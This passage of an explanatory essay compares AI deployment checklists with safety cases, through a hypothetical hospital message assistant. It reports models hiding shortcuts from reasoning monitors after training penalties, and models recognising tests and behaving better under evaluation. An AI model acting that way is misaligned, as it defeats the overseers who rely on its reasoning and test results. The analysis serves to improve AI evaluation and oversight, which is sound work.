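Word counts are a crude measure of quality, since "We collected no personal data" is only five words and could be a complete answer. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length, which would probably make explanations longer but not better. A form that rejects contradictory answers would be more useful, and it would be easy to build. Jinnath and Zhao also found that authors who answer yes sometimes cite a section of their paper that doesn't address the question. When asked about risks to society, some cite a "Limitations" section that discusses only technical problems. A verifier who checks that the evidence exists without reading it would miss this.

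Incentives may explain some of the carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which Magnusson and colleagues found that some authors had given the same answer to every question. They also found that papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because good researchers can truthfully answer yes more often, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to answer yes regardless of what they did.

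*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies from six years that used interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods. These methods can show that a team discussed a risk, but not whether fewer people were harmed. Google's ML Test Score interviews and the Carnegie Mellon trial of outside assurance have the same limitation.

A group of hospitals could run a better study by introducing a deployment checklist for their AI tools in random order, as the Norwegian surgeons did, and counting harmful errors. Suppose 0.2 percent of replies contain a harmful error and the checklist halves that. Detecting the difference would take about 23,500 replies from before the checklist and as many from after it, all reviewed by someone who doesn't know which group they belong to. In practice, more replies would be needed because errors by the same system tend to be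 similar. The study would be expensive, but it would cost little compared with what hospitals spend on the tools.

### A hazard nobody listed

Even if checklists help on average, a system can pass every item on a good one and still be unsafe. The simplest reason is that the list leaves something out.

Suppose the hospital's assistant works so well that patients get replies within minutes. Some patients with chest pain now write to the hospital first, when they would once have called an ambulance. The assistant gives them all the right advice, so C1 is still a yes, but they have lost several minutes. None of the six conditions covers this, because the staff only asked how the assistant could make a mistake, and this delay happens because patients have come to rely on its fast replies.

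A longer list helps only with hazards that someone has thought of. The surgical checklist partly addresses this with open questions. Before the incision, the surgeon describes critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises concerns about that particular patient. Madaio and colleagues suggest that AI teams learn from structural engineering, where checklists confirm that the right people have met to discuss risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. The hospital could add an item requiring a nurse, a patient and a safety officer to spend an hour looking for missing hazards. Each hazard they identified would then need its own condition.

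Specifying acceptable behaviour gets harder as AI systems take on more open-ended work. Developers can specify a correct dose, but not what an AI agent running a company should do each day, because its owners employ it to come up with things they haven't thought of. The conditions would have to cover its general behaviour, such as whether it obeys the law and accepts correction, which is much harder to test.

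### A measure that improves while the system gets worse

A condition can also address the right hazard but use the wrong measure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an example. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

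Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model not to mention its shortcuts.

A checklist item might say, "The model's reasoning mentions shortcuts in fewer than 5 percent of tasks." A model that mentioned them in 10 percent before this training would mention them in about 4 percent afterwards, so it would go from failing the item to passing it. But the people who rely on the reasoning to catch bad behaviour would be worse off. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

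The hospital's C2 has a milder version of the problem. It counts errors only in drafts that state a dose, so the assistant could pass by stating doses only in easy cases and otherwise telling people to ask a pharmacist. Ontario's compliance figures may have had the same problem, if they measured how often someone filled in the form.

A second measure can help, as the limit on false alarms does for C1. For C2, it could be the share of dose questions that get a usable answer. Testers can inspect the finished work for signs of shortcuts, whatever appears in the model's reasoning. Keeping the approval measure out of training also helps. A model trained to do well on a measure may learn to satisfy only that measure, and the result is then no longer good evidence of anything else.

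### A model that recognises the test

Calculations like the one for C1 assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is no longer a safe assumption for frontier models.

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from about 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like a test.

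Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Bengio and colleagues also write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

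The share of transcripts that mention testing is only a rough guide to how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because a model may mention a test without acting differently, or recognise one without mentioning it. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the model believed the situations were real.

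More tests of the same kind don't help if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5 percent of real cases, but recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Tests would then find bad behaviour in only about 0.5 percent of cases. The model would have a 22 percent chance of passing 299 tests in a row, which would seem to show a rate below 1 percent. With 100,000 tests, the developer would have a precise estimate of about 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

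Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also monitor its behaviour after release. The hospital has an easier option, which is to run the assistant on live messages for a fortnight while nurses write all the replies themselves. The assistant would face the same kind of messages as after release, but its drafts would never reach patients. There is little reason to think a message assistant would behave well only when tested, but the trial would also reveal ordinary differences between old messages and new ones.

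### A setting that changes after approval

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how people could lose control of AI systems, distinguish three factors outside the model that affect risk. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as access to email. Permissions are what the system is allowed to do with them. The researchers expect economic and strategic pressure to widen all three over time.

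Each step can seem harmless. In March, the hospital lets its assistant read patients' records so that the drafts are more specific. In May, it lets the assistant book appointments. In July, nurses are short of time, so a manager allows routine replies to go out without approval. The model and its instructions stay the same throughout, so someone who checks only the version number would think the approval still held.

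The July change could matter most. If nurses had been catching three-quarters of the wrong doses, four times as many would now reach patients, even though the assistant is no worse. Nurses will probably also catch fewer errors, without anyone deciding to change the process, if the hospital loses staff and each nurse has twice as many drafts to approve.

The July change technically breaks the operating conditions, which require a nurse to approve each reply, but people forget a document they completed in January. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether a system needs each affordance for its task and giving it the fewest permissions the task allows. The hospital could list the assistant's permissions next to the version number and have the software refuse any addition the safety officer hasn't signed.

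Monitoring after launch would catch some of the problems that a passed checklist misses, if it covers the right things. Participants in workshops run by Madaio and colleagues said their teams typically tracked speed, revenue and the number of users after launch, but had no process for tracking fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand.

### A safety case for one condition

Unlike a checklist, a safety case starts with a claim about safety. Its writer breaks that claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, gives evidence for each and answers objections. Regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

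Suppose that before the launch, the safety officer asks for a short safety case to go with C1. Its claim is that patients who write about an emergency will get advice to seek urgent help at least as quickly as they did before the assistant was introduced.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recognises emergencies | No misses in 400; upper bound 0.75% | The test included only messages that two doctors agreed were emergencies, so it had no borderline cases | Test 200 messages on which doctors disagreed, and report them separately |
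| The advice reaches the patient quickly | In the trial week, nurses approved most urgent drafts within ten minutes | One correct draft waited almost four hours at night | Urgent drafts set off an alarm for the nurse on duty; test this for a week |
| The patient reads the advice | None yet | Someone who feels ill may not look at the screen again | A nurse phones if the patient hasn't opened the reply within ten minutes |
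| Patients don't write when they should call an ambulance | None before launch | Fast replies may encourage them to write | Show the emergency number above the message box, and count emergency messages every month |

The second row is the most alarming because the advice to call an ambulance sat in a queue for almost four hours, where the patient couldn't see it. C1 was still correctly a yes because the draft contained that advice, and C4 was a yes because the log recorded both the draft and the approval. The staff had chosen to count misses in the drafts rather than the replies because that was stricter, and nobody noticed that this left out the delay.

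A checklist could include an item on delays, and the hospital should now add one. But the original six items didn't require anyone to explain why a yes to C1 meant that patients with emergencies would be all right. The safety case does require that explanation, and a person trying to write it would notice the gap.

The first row shows a weakness in the specification. Requiring two doctors to agree made the results easy to mark, but it also removed the hardest messages from the test. These borderline cases need their own threshold, because one reasonable doctor might send the patient to hospital and another might not.

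Readers can also see which facts the argument depends on. If the hospital cuts the number of night nurses, anyone reading the second row can see that its evidence is out of date.

### Persuasive and wrong

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, concluded that the safety case was badly flawed and that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. More than 40 percent of the hazards in the safety case were still marked "open" and about 30 percent were "unclassified".

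Someone who starts from the claim that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that supports it. A long, well-written argument can also lead reviewers to assume that somebody has checked the details. For the Nimrod, a simple list of open items and a rule that every item be closed might have helped more than the argument did.

Safety cases also take a lot of work. The one above covers only one condition of a fairly simple system, yet it requires a test with borderline messages, a new alarm and another trial week. A safety case for a frontier model may run to hundreds of pages. Its reviewers need to understand both the technology and how arguments go wrong, and such people are even scarcer than those who can recheck test results.

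Two reviewers may also disagree about whether a safety case's argument is convincing, and there is no pass mark to settle it. People can overlook a hazard when writing a safety case, just as they can when writing a checklist, and if a model behaves well only in tests, the test evidence is misleading in either format. There is little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents, so the evidence for them is probably weaker than the evidence for surgical checklists.

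### Using both

The two methods fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, was first published in 2020 and combines the two. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and provides long lists of topics for the case to address. Some topics are mandatory, some require an explanation if omitted, and the rest are optional. The lists also include known pitfalls, so a team can learn from others' mistakes.

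The UL 4600 checklist is used to check whether the team has considered each topic. A yes means that the safety case addresses the topic. The argument and an independent assessor have to establish whether it does so well. UL 4600 doesn't set a required level of vehicle safety or specify which tests a vehicle must pass, so a manufacturer could cover every topic and still argue for too low a standard.

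The standard also requires manufacturers to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken after launch that would show if part of the safety case is no longer true. The hospital could track how long urgent drafts wait for approval. If the wait exceeded ten minutes more than once in a month, the second step of the argument would have failed, and the hospital would have to reopen the case even if every item on its checklist were still marked yes.

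It makes sense for the hospital to write a full safety case for emergencies and doses, where a mistake could kill someone, rather than for all six conditions. A checklist item is enough for C6, since it's easy to check whether a notice is on a website. Each gap the safety case reveals can become a new checklist item, so the next team to deploy an assistant starts from a better list. That team will still have to ask what the list leaves out.
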